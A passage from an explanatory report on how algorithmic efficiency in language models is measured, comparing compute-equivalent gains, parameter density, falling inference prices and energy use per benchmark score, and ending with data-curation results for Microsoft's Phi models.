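On the four steady benchmarks, the share of newer models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. Taken at face value, a boundary that doesn't move means an efficiency multiplier of 1. However, the test is fairly blunt because it measures only how many models are above the boundary, not how far the boundary would have to shift to cover them. Averaged over all six benchmarks, even a flat line that disregards compute missed by only 3.6 points, against 2.2 for the S-curve. The additional models, which include newer families such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, are better evidence. The old boundary still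 lay above nearly all of them except on mathematics.

The two benchmarks that moved, MATH Level 5 and IFEval, are also the two on which post-training helps most. Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but fall well short of it on these two, and post-training makes up the difference. Because the method does not count post-training compute, better post-training appears as an efficiency gain on both tests.

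### Turning the shifts into multipliers

Zhang and colleagues quantify the shift only in a second fit, which uses parameter count instead of compute. Between the earliest and latest models, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 (a gain of 6.2 logits) and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro (1.8 logits).

| | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
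| Gain at 13 billion parameters, in logits | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Early slope, per unit of log size | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Late slope, per unit of log size | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Multiplier with the early slope | over 60 billion | infinite |
| Multiplier with the late slope | about 3,600 | about 48 |

The multipliers are calculated on the assumption that the fit uses natural logarithms. The early slope gives the standard definition of the gain, but its results are absurdly high because early models of all sizes did badly. The late slope gives the alternative definition, which is how much smaller a new model could be and still match the old score. Even these figures overstate the savings in training compute, because developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. The starting scores are also close to the floor, since guessing earns about 10% on MMLU-Pro.

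Mathematics has the larger multiplier because its score rose by more than three times as many logits, even though its slope is steeper in both periods. Something raised mathematics scores in particular, whether better training for the skill, practice on the question type or leaked answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested for leaks with a different pair of benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition held in February 2025, so models released before then can't have trained on its questions. MATH-500 is an older set that was public before any of the models came out. If both scores are S-curves in compute, their logits should lie roughly on a straight line, and a leak of AIME questions would lift later models above it:

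logit(AIME) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after 6 February 2025, otherwise 0)

Across 90 models, γ was positive, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. This is weak evidence against a large leak of AIME questions, and it doesn't rule out a modest one. If newer models had also seen more of MATH-500, the effects of the two leaks would partly cancel. The probe also doesn't examine MATH Level 5, where the boundary moved.

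Scores on an earlier version of the leaderboard are more suspect. Those on GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first two periods. By the third, scores on all six benchmarks had stopped improving, and extra compute helped little or not at all on every benchmark except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these tests were either too old or badly contaminated. Among leading models tested by Epoch AI, scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME do not rise with training compute, while scores on GPQA Diamond clearly do. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from those two mathematics tests would therefore be almost meaningless.

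### Why a steady boundary and a 7.5-fold gain can both be right

Mertens and colleagues drew on much of the same leaderboard and found a shared gain of 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro, one of the steady benchmarks. Differences in dates explain most of the conflict. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, models from October 2023 to June 2024 scored 0.702 logits above those from the previous year at equal compute. Models from July 2024 to March 2025 scored 0.692 above the same baseline. The gain had therefore reached about 7.8 times by the middle period and did not grow afterward. Zhang and colleagues' first period ends in June 2024, so their comparisons start at the point where the shared gain stopped growing.

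The two studies also track different models. A regression follows the average, which rises when weak developers catch up, even if the best models do not improve. The estimate also depends on which models the sample includes. Applying the conversion formula to the other samples in Mertens and colleagues gives very different gains on the same benchmark over the same period.

| Sample | Models | Slope | Later-period advantage, in logits | Multiplier |
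|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5 |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.31 (not significant) | 2.2 |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 0.26 (not significant) | 1.7 |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51 |

The larger models improved by only slightly more logits than the full sample did. Most of the increase from 7.5 to 51 comes from their shallower slope; with the full sample's slope, the figure would be about 10. Estimates can therefore differ thirtyfold within one benchmark, even when the skill tested is the same.

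Compute efficiency differs even more between developers than between periods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses training compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. They call this advantage "secret sauce", but it includes datasets and teacher models as well as clever methods. The compute figures for closed models are estimates by outsiders. The advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 41-fold spread between single models is in addition to these differences between developers.

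Such differences matter most below the frontier. The training compute of the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. Minitron is a distilled model, so the 50-fold figure leaves out most of the compute used to produce it. At the frontier, growth in compute accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which by itself predicts a rise of 2.9 logits, more than the 2.5 that occurred.

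Mertens and colleagues also find a larger efficiency gain in mathematics (11 times) than on MMLU-Pro (7.5 times), and they suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. The gap is much smaller than in Zhang and colleagues' size-based fit, which would be expected if a minority of developers focused heavily on mathematics and the average improved more slowly.

### A separate rate for each score level

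MIRI researcher Aaron Scher estimates that once someone has reached a capability, the training compute needed to reach it again falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This catch-up rate can exceed the rate of progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader's outputs and already know that the goal is attainable. Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted the frontier separately for each score threshold.

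| Score threshold | Fall in compute per year | Models on the trend line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 times | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 |
| 10 | 70 times | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 |
| 15 | 11 times | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 |
| 20 | 9 times | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 |
| 25 | 210 times | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 |
| 30 | 17 times | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 |
| 35 | 26 times | 5 | Jan – Sep 2025 |
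| 40 | 17 times | 6 | Jan – Sep 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000 times | 6 | Feb – Sep 2025 |
| 50 | 2 times | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 |
| 55 | 11 times | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 |
| 60 | 6 times | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 |

The median is 16. The figure of about 57 comes from averaging the logarithms, weighted by how reliable Scher judged each threshold to be, with no weight on the top three. It depends heavily on the threshold of 45. Without that threshold, the same weights give about 25.

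That row also shows how the method can go wrong. xAI's Grok 3, the first model in the data to score 45, used a lot of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, but algorithms did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Without Grok 3, the compute needed still falls by around 3,000 times a year, because the remaining points lie within a few months of each other and converting to a yearly rate magnifies small differences. At the three lowest thresholds, GPT-4 is the first model only because weaker early models lack either a score or a compute estimate, so those trends probably start too high.

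Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently, were responsible for the result. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah also objected that a method whose estimates range from 2 to 30,000 is unreliable whichever models are included. Adding models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, raises the estimate at one threshold above 10^16. Scher accepts that no particular figure deserves confidence, but replies that 11 of the 12 thresholds still give estimates above the traditional 3 times a year. This supports a rate above 3 for this kind of catching up, but it doesn't show that the rate differs between levels of ability.

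Shah also thinks the rates overstate real progress, because later models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks or seen their questions, and more likely to reason at length. Scher regards reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress, while Shah points out that it shifts compute from training to use. Scher compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier. The newer model used about one-eleventh of the training compute and scored higher when reasoning, though it wrote about seven times as much text. But the two base models, before any reasoning training, were also very close in ability, so most of the saving in training compute for this pair doesn't depend on reasoning.

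Scher and Shah disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Both forecast how far the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher's central forecast was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200, and Shah's was about 13-fold. Scher took the slower fall in the price of a fixed score as a small reason to expect less than the headline rates.

### Counting parameters instead of compute

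*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures efficiency by parameter count. A model's "capability density" is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the model's actual parameter count. A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

To find the reference size, the researchers trained six small models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve that relates model size and amount of training text to prediction error on the test answers. They fitted a second, S-shaped curve, which also draws on established open models, to convert prediction error into a benchmark score. They then worked backwards through both curves from a model's score to its reference size, assuming one trillion tokens of training text. Across 29 open base models and five benchmarks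 covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about a 12-fold increase per year.

Density is an efficiency multiplier in parameters, so it can rise while training compute stays the same or grows. For example, training a small model on ten times as much text raises its density but uses ten times as much compute. Estimating density also requires extrapolating the reference curve from 800 million parameters to models many times larger. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, but their headline rate pools all five benchmarks.

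*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measures one skill, the recall of facts. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, a tenfold increase in parameters added 14.9 percentage points to accuracy. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 points a month, whereas the general trend, in which density doubles every 3.5 months, would imply 1.29. The observed gain is equivalent to multiplying parameters by about 1.3 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain, compared with 11 for the general trend. Fact recall improves strongly with size, so a shallow slope between size and accuracy can't explain the low multiplier. The contrast with reasoning is less direct, because the faster rate comes from other models and from a mix of tests that includes MMLU, which is largely about knowledge.

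### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* replaces the single multiplier with a function of compute, and a revised version of its experiments shows why the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, prediction error followed these curves:

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. At equal error, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so every tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9 times at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolation gives 77 times for 2017 compute budgets and 352 times for 2023 budgets.

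Most other improvements, including newer ways of encoding word order, normalising signals and scheduling training, gave roughly the same small gain at every scale tested. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over the LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but combining the improvements in one model gave a 7.9-fold gain. This supports Davidson and colleagues' suspicion that multiplying separate gains overestimates the total.

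*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that all the methods it considers gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM by 2023. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 compute budget is thousands of times beyond the measured range. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times.

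If gains do grow with compute, part of what looks like algorithmic progress over time is growth in compute. A developer who trained the same modern design every year with more compute would see its efficiency multiplier grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* holds compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP and finds that efficiency doubles about every 13 months, compared with 8 in the traditional estimate. Almost all of the progress at that fixed scale comes from the one-off switch to transformers.

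The same mechanism could make multipliers differ across score levels and benchmarks, because models have to be compared at higher compute on a harder test. Zhang and colleagues' data offer some support for this in mathematics. Among their newest models, the boundary on MATH Level 5 rose mainly at high compute and hardly at all at low compute. Scher's thresholds do not support it, because the yearly rates should rise with the score if larger compute budgets brought larger gains. Instead, the rates jump between 9 and 210 at neighbouring thresholds and are lowest near the top.

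## The price of reaching a fixed score

Training compute is hardest to compare for the most widely used models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep it secret. But they publish the prices they charge software developers per token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), and records of those prices go back to 2021. Analysts can therefore track the lowest price of reaching a given score without knowing a model's size or how it was trained.

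The price of answering one benchmark question is roughly a product of four factors:

**price = tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × markup**

The price of reaching a fixed score is the product of four factors: operations per token, tokens used, cost per operation and markup. The developer's methods mainly affect the first two. A small, well-trained model needs fewer operations per token, while a reasoning model usually writes more tokens. The cost per operation depends on chips, electricity and how many customers' requests a chip handles at once. The markup is the ratio of price to cost, and it drops below 1 when a company sells at a loss. A tenfold price fall might therefore mean that methods became ten times as efficient, or that they became twice as efficient while hardware became 1.4 times cheaper and markups shrank by a factor of 3.6.

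### Epoch AI's range of 9 to 900

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025) covers six benchmarks. The researchers used the scores of well-known models as thresholds and, for each threshold, listed the later models that reached it at a new lowest price per token. They then fitted a trend to the logarithms of those prices. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold per year. Across all benchmarks and thresholds, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

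Epoch AI's fitted prices give a rate of price change for each of the 21 trend lines. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

| Model that sets the threshold | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2021) | 12 | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 16 | | | | | |
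| GPT-3.5 Turbo (early to mid-2023) | 9 | | 18 | | 9† | 10 |
| GPT-4 (early to mid-2023) | 16 | 40† | | 73† | 36 | 76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 36 | 47† | 175† | 160† | | 245 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 900† | 700† | 700† | | 180 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | | 250 | | | | |

† The last point on the trend line is Phi 4.

Phi 4, a small Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic, textbook-style text, is the final and cheapest point on 9 of the 21 lines, including the three steepest. The 900-fold figure is based on only four models released within seven months, so any one of them can change it substantially. Phi 4 scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, exactly the threshold set by GPT-4o, and a slightly lower score would have excluded it from that fit.

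The 900-fold fall at that level is a yearly rate, extrapolated from a 63-fold fall in less than a year, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The largest fall in the data, from $60 to $0.07 for GPT-3's score on MMLU, took nearly three years. Epoch AI notes that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last.

The rate of price decline varies more with the threshold than with the benchmark. For any one threshold model, the rates on different benchmarks differ by a factor of seven at most. Across thresholds, the rates differ by a factor of 22 on GPQA Diamond, about 25 on Chatbot Arena and nearly 40 on MATH-500. Prices usually fall faster for newer thresholds. This could mean that progress sped up in 2024, that prices fall fastest soon after someone first reaches a score, or that short trend lines give extreme results. These data can't distinguish between these explanations.

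The price of reaching an old threshold also can't fall below that of the cheapest model on sale. Six of the lines for older thresholds end with the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, at $0.07. It scored 75% on MMLU, far above the 43.9% threshold set by GPT-3. The data include no weaker model at a lower price for buyers who needed only GPT-3's level.

### Counting the whole answer

A price per token doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens a model needs. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, instead divide the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer. If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds one time in four, a correct answer costs 8 cents. According to *The Price of Progress*, they found that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, which has 30. Both benchmarks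 test competition mathematics, so the subject can't explain the nearly eightfold gap. Their measure differs slightly from the price of a fixed score, because a cheap model that is usually wrong can still have the lowest cost per correct answer if checking its answers costs nothing.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues count tokens too, but keep the score fixed. For *The Price of Progress* they collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and took the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied those prices by the number of tokens that Epoch AI recorded when it ran each benchmark. Then they fitted, separately for each benchmark,

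log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time, so β₂ gives the yearly price change at a constant score. Their main sample keeps only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported faults in real software, and open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run.

| Benchmark | Sample | Yearly price fall | 90% interval | Price points |
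|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | frontier | 5.3 times | 2.4–11.5 | 53 |
| | frontier, open-weight | 4.6 times | 2.2–9.6 | 35 |
| | all models | 3.8 times | 2.1–6.8 | 135 |
| Mock AIME | frontier | 11.7 times | 5.3–25.9 | 42 |
| | frontier, open-weight | 4.7 times | 1.9–11.3 | 30 |
| | all models | 7.0 times | 3.7–13.2 | 109 |
| SWE-bench Verified | frontier | 4.7 times | 0.7–32.2 | 13 |
| | all models | 1.6 times | 0.4–6.9 | 21 |

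The headline estimate of 5 to 10 times a year comes from the frontier samples for GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME. The intervals for these two benchmarks overlap so much that their rates may not differ, and the interval for SWE-bench Verified is consistent with no progress. The samples also contain fewer models than price points, because a model appears again whenever its price changes. The full GPQA Diamond set has 138 price points but only 93 models.

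These rates are far below Epoch AI's upper figures. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues give three reasons for the difference: they count the extra tokens that newer models write, exclude the market's turbulent first year, and have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The rates of decline again differ widely when they split GPQA Diamond by score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that the stronger models may have gained more from distillation, or from designs that activate only part of the network for each token. The difference may also reflect how long models had been able to reach each score. GPT-4 had reached 33% a year before the data begin, while scores above 60% first became possible during the period studied. The top band therefore covers prices in the first months after a breakthrough, while the lowest covers a market that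 had already settled.

### Removing hardware and competition

*The Price of Progress* isolates the effect of better methods by removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition from the fall in prices. Hardware of constant performance became about 30% cheaper each year, so the researchers divide the price fall by 1.43. To account for competition, they use open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to costs because any company can host them. A faster price fall among closed models therefore suggests shrinking markups. Applying both adjustments to the frontier estimates gives the following factors, which multiply to the total.

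| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly price fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Including closed models | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder, credited to better methods | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The gap between the two benchmarks almost disappears. If the second row measures competition, the faster fall in mathematics came from pricing, and methods improved by a factor of about 3 a year on both benchmarks. But closed developers may also have found cheaper ways to do mathematics that open models lacked, in which case the second row would also include technical progress. The intervals are wide enough that the close match could be due to chance.

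The factor of 3 also depends on the frontier sample. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would produce. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suspect that many developers aim for speed or for skills that these benchmarks don't measure.

Some evidence suggests that pricing contributes to the spread across score levels. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an online essay, finds that prices fell less among open-licence models than in the market as a whole, and that the falls differed less between quality levels. *The Price of Progress* still finds faster falls for its higher-scoring open models, so pricing probably doesn't explain all of the spread.

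Tadepalli uses the estimate of 3.2 from GPQA Diamond in a model of how AI might speed up AI research. Because that estimate comes from a small set of open models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates based on training. The pooled estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. That range accounts for more of the uncertainty in the model's conclusions than all other inputs combined.

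In the same data, controlling for the cost of running the test lowers the measured rate of progress more on GPQA Diamond than on the mock AIME, a difference that markups alone do not explain. Frontier scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 with the control, so about half of the progress went along with higher spending per question. On the mock AIME, the rate fell only from 2.6 logits to 2.2. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of use. That is only partly convincing, since models with this training tend to write much longer answers. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model holds the record has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark.

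### Two regressions on the same prices

A regression has to attribute the scatter in the data to something. *The Price of Progress* predicts price from score and date, which treats all the scatter as variation in price. It also reports fits in the other direction, which predict score from price and date. These imply a yearly price fall of 10^(date coefficient / price coefficient), the same form as the compute-equivalent gain. (This assumes logarithms to base 10, which the published fit statistics imply.)

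*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) makes a similar comparison for two programming benchmarks. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after seeing the results. Aider Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages. The analysis tracks the cost of the cheapest model to reach each accuracy level, at intervals of five percentage points. It scales each cost curve to start at 1, pools the curves, and fits two lines, one minimising errors in cost and the other minimising errors in date.

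| Benchmark | Yearly fall, scatter attributed to price | Yearly fall, scatter attributed to score or date |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 29 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 17 times |
| WeirdML | 33 times | 146 times |
| Aider Polyglot | 31 times | 3,200 times |

On the first three benchmarks, changing the direction of the regression multiplies the estimate by 2.5 to 3.5, which is at least as large as the biggest difference between those benchmarks in either column. The choice matters even more for the two programming tests, whose rates are almost the same with one method but differ by a factor of more than 20 with the other. Aider Polyglot had only about a year of results, so a small change in the slope greatly changes the annual rate. The true rate is probably between the two columns, because prices and scores are both noisy.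 The headline figure in the programming analysis is a compromise between the two, a halving of cost every two months, or about 65-fold a year for WeirdML.

That analysis also applied prices from the summer of 2025 to models from earlier years. Closed models usually keep their launch price, but hosts of open models lower their prices over time, so some early models could look cheaper than they were. The order of releases also affects the estimates, as it did for training compute with Grok 3. OpenAI launched o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini together, but if o1-mini had come out a day later, the data would have shown a sudden, steep drop in cost.

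### New thresholds fall fastest

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, applies one method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It tracks the lowest cost per question at which any model reached a given score, so the measure accounts for the number of tokens used. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

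*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, breaks the average down in two ways.

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13 times |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 times |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 times |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75 times |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7 times |

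The yearly rate of price decline differs by a factor of less than 3 between the slowest and fastest benchmarks, but by a factor of 16 between a new score threshold and a two-year-old one. Someone who compared a new threshold in chess with an old one in mathematics could easily conclude that the price of AI was falling much faster in chess, although on average it fell faster in mathematics.

A threshold's age also explains why striking examples exceed the average. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, uses this 725-fold fall to illustrate the average fall of 13-fold a year, but it amounts to roughly 80-fold a year, close to the rate for a brand-new threshold. If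 the rate slows evenly between the two published figures, a typical price falls about 37-fold in its first year and 9-fold in its second.

In the 2025 data, prices fell faster for newer thresholds, which could have meant that progress was speeding up. Roodman and Bye's finding that the price of a given score falls more slowly over time partly settles this question. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, before competition removes it. Savings from better methods may also be largest early on, since the first model to reach a score is seldom designed to be cheap, and later developers can distil it into a smaller one. Some of the early fall also comes from using the first model as the baseline, because if that model is wasteful, almost any successor looks like a large improvement.

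Much of the narrowing comes from averaging as well as the common method. The 9 to 900 range covered 21 combinations of benchmark and threshold, while the newer range of 7 to 19 compares whole benchmarks. Averaging the 2025 rates within each benchmark on a logarithmic scale gives about 16 for MMLU and 200 for MATH Level 5, a 13-fold spread instead of a 100-fold one. The remaining reduction, from a factor of 13 to less than 3, comes from the longer period, the use of cost per question and a different choice of benchmarks.

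That choice may make the spread look smaller than it is. All five benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and none of the categories covers writing or the recall of obscure facts. Recall barely improved at a fixed model size in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, so a price series for it might look very different. Among the skills the report covers, the twofold advantage of mathematics over games is plausible, because developers have put great effort into mathematics and have had little commercial reason to make their models better at chess.

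In a comment on the summary, the reader Nils H. Lehr objects that AI companies make large losses, so investors fund part of the price decline. A constant subsidy would lower the price without changing its rate of decline, but a growing one would exaggerate the decline. Another reader, Mira, argues that the cost of finished work includes retries, checking and human approval, and should fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling in 2025–2026, as reasoning models used more tokens.

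### Checking prices against energy

Energy use is free of markups and subsidies, so it can test some of the assumptions behind the price studies. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) recorded the processors' energy use while 86 open-weight models answered seven benchmarks. The models came out between July 2024 and August 2026 and ran on six hardware platforms, always with a full queue of requests. Running many models with reasoning on and off gave 134 configurations. The comparison is a snapshot, so it gives no yearly rate to compare with the 13-fold price fall, but it does show how the separate factors behave.

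Hardware is the easiest factor to remove. Yang and Armour ran one group of models on four platforms. Energy use ranged from about half to 2.2 times that on the reference machine, but the ranking of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.99). This supports dividing every price trend by a single hardware factor, as *The Price of Progress* does, and makes new chips an unlikely source of differences between benchmarks.

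Token counts are a much less reliable guide to energy use. Ranking two configurations by the number of tokens they produce gives the wrong order in 18–24% of pairs. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B, both without reasoning, produced almost the same number of tokens but differed 23-fold in energy use. Energy per token is also insufficient on its own, because it leaves out the length of the answer. Switching reasoning on multiplied total energy use by 3.7 on average. It raised the overall score by a median of 4.5 points, though 8 of the 44 models tested both ways scored lower with reasoning on.

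The cost of generating a token varies even for a single model. In long answers, the last tokens took 2 to 5 times as much energy as the first, partly because the processor could handle fewer requests at once. Yang and Armour also cite measurements in which energy per token varied several-fold with the number of simultaneous requests. A seller who gains customers can therefore cut prices without changing the model, and the cut would appear as progress in a price series.

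A model's score depends partly on how many tokens it is allowed to use. Yang and Armour stopped answers at 32,000 tokens on their hardest tests and counted unfinished answers as wrong. When they reran four reasoning models with higher limits, scores on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points, and the models used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved from last of the four to first. A fixed score set just above a model's capped result would have excluded that model, even though it could have reached the score with a higher token limit.

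Models with similar scores also differ widely in energy use at any one time. Among those above 80% on AIME, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours, a 33-fold spread that partly reflects differences in hardware. On a single machine, Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B-A4B without it, and scored two points lower. These gaps are larger than the average fall in price over a year. A trend fitted to the frontier excludes less efficient models, but it shifts abruptly whenever an unusually efficient one appears, as it did with Phi 4.

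Energy use is a poor guide to the price of reaching a fixed score. Yang and Armour estimate that, for the same output, the processors cost $24,000 to $34,000 to buy and $500 to $1,700 a year to power. Neither energy use nor price includes training compute, which can rise while both fall.

*The Price of Progress* cites an energy trend in support of its price-based estimate of about 3-fold a year, but the trend supports that estimate less than it appears to. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, found a 3.1-fold efficiency gain from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant, or roughly 1.8-fold a year. That is close to the 1.7-fold yearly price fall in the lowest GPQA Diamond band, and well below the estimate for frontier models.

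## Training on code, mathematics and textbook-style text

Released models differ in many ways at once, so surveys and price records can't show which change produced a gain. Researchers can isolate the effect of data by training two models of the same size, with the same compute, on different text. If one writes better programs but answers fewer trivia questions correctly, the text caused both differences. Minerva was only a partial test because it was made by training PaLM further on technical text.

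Most of these experiments use a single model size, so they measure the numerator of the compute-equivalent gain but not the scaling slope. For programming, published scores from larger models can provide the slope.

### The Phi series

Microsoft's phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short Python functions. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, describe its three sources of training text:

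- GPT-4 rated about 100,000 code files by their educational value to a beginner. A small classifier learned to predict these ratings and cut 35 billion tokens of public Python code to about 6 billion.
- GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. The prompts varied the topic and the intended reader, because the model otherwise repeated itself.
- GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 short exercises with solutions (180 million tokens), which the researchers saved for fine-tuning.

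Filtering helped even without the synthetic text. On HumanEval, a 350-million-parameter model levelled off at 12.2% after about 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code. The same model reached 17.7% after about 75 billion tokens of filtered code, and 20.1% with the synthetic textbooks added. The unfiltered run had stopped improving, so training a model of that size longer on the same code would not have closed the gap.

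The full phi-1 scored 29% before training on the exercises and 50.6% after. The table compares Phi models with larger models that scored about the same or lower. The last column is calculated using six operations per parameter per token and, for phi-4, assuming that both models trained on the same amount of text.

| Phi model | Parameters | Tokens in training | HumanEval | Larger model | Its score | Ratio of training compute |
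|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 before exercises | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 29% | CodeGen-Mono, 16.1 billion | 29.3% | 140 |
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 54 billion | 50.6% | StarCoder with a helpful prompt, 15.5 billion | 40.8% | 220 |
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 34.1% | StarCoder, 15.5 billion | 33.6% | 80 |
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 10 trillion | 82.6% | Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 80.4% | 5 |

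For phi-1, the ratio of 220 is a lower bound, because phi-1 beat StarCoder by ten points. The logit formula gives a much higher figure. Two CodeGen models trained on the same text, one 46 times the size of the other, scored 29.3% and 12.8%, a slope of 0.62 logits per tenfold increase in compute. Extending that line to phi-1's score of 50.6% implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 3,700. On the same line, a CodeGen model would need about 450 billion parameters to match phi-1, and nobody trained one that large. PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion parameters, reached only 35.9%, so the line may well flatten before that point.

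Neither figure includes the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations per parameter, so the 1.2 billion synthetic tokens took roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about as much as training phi-1. Including this compute would roughly halve the multipliers, which would still exclude the compute used to train GPT-3.5.

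The ratio is much smaller for phi-4, probably because the models it was compared with were stronger. StarCoder was trained mostly on ordinary public code, whereas by 2024 other developers were also curating their data and generating synthetic text.

### What the Phi models gained and lost

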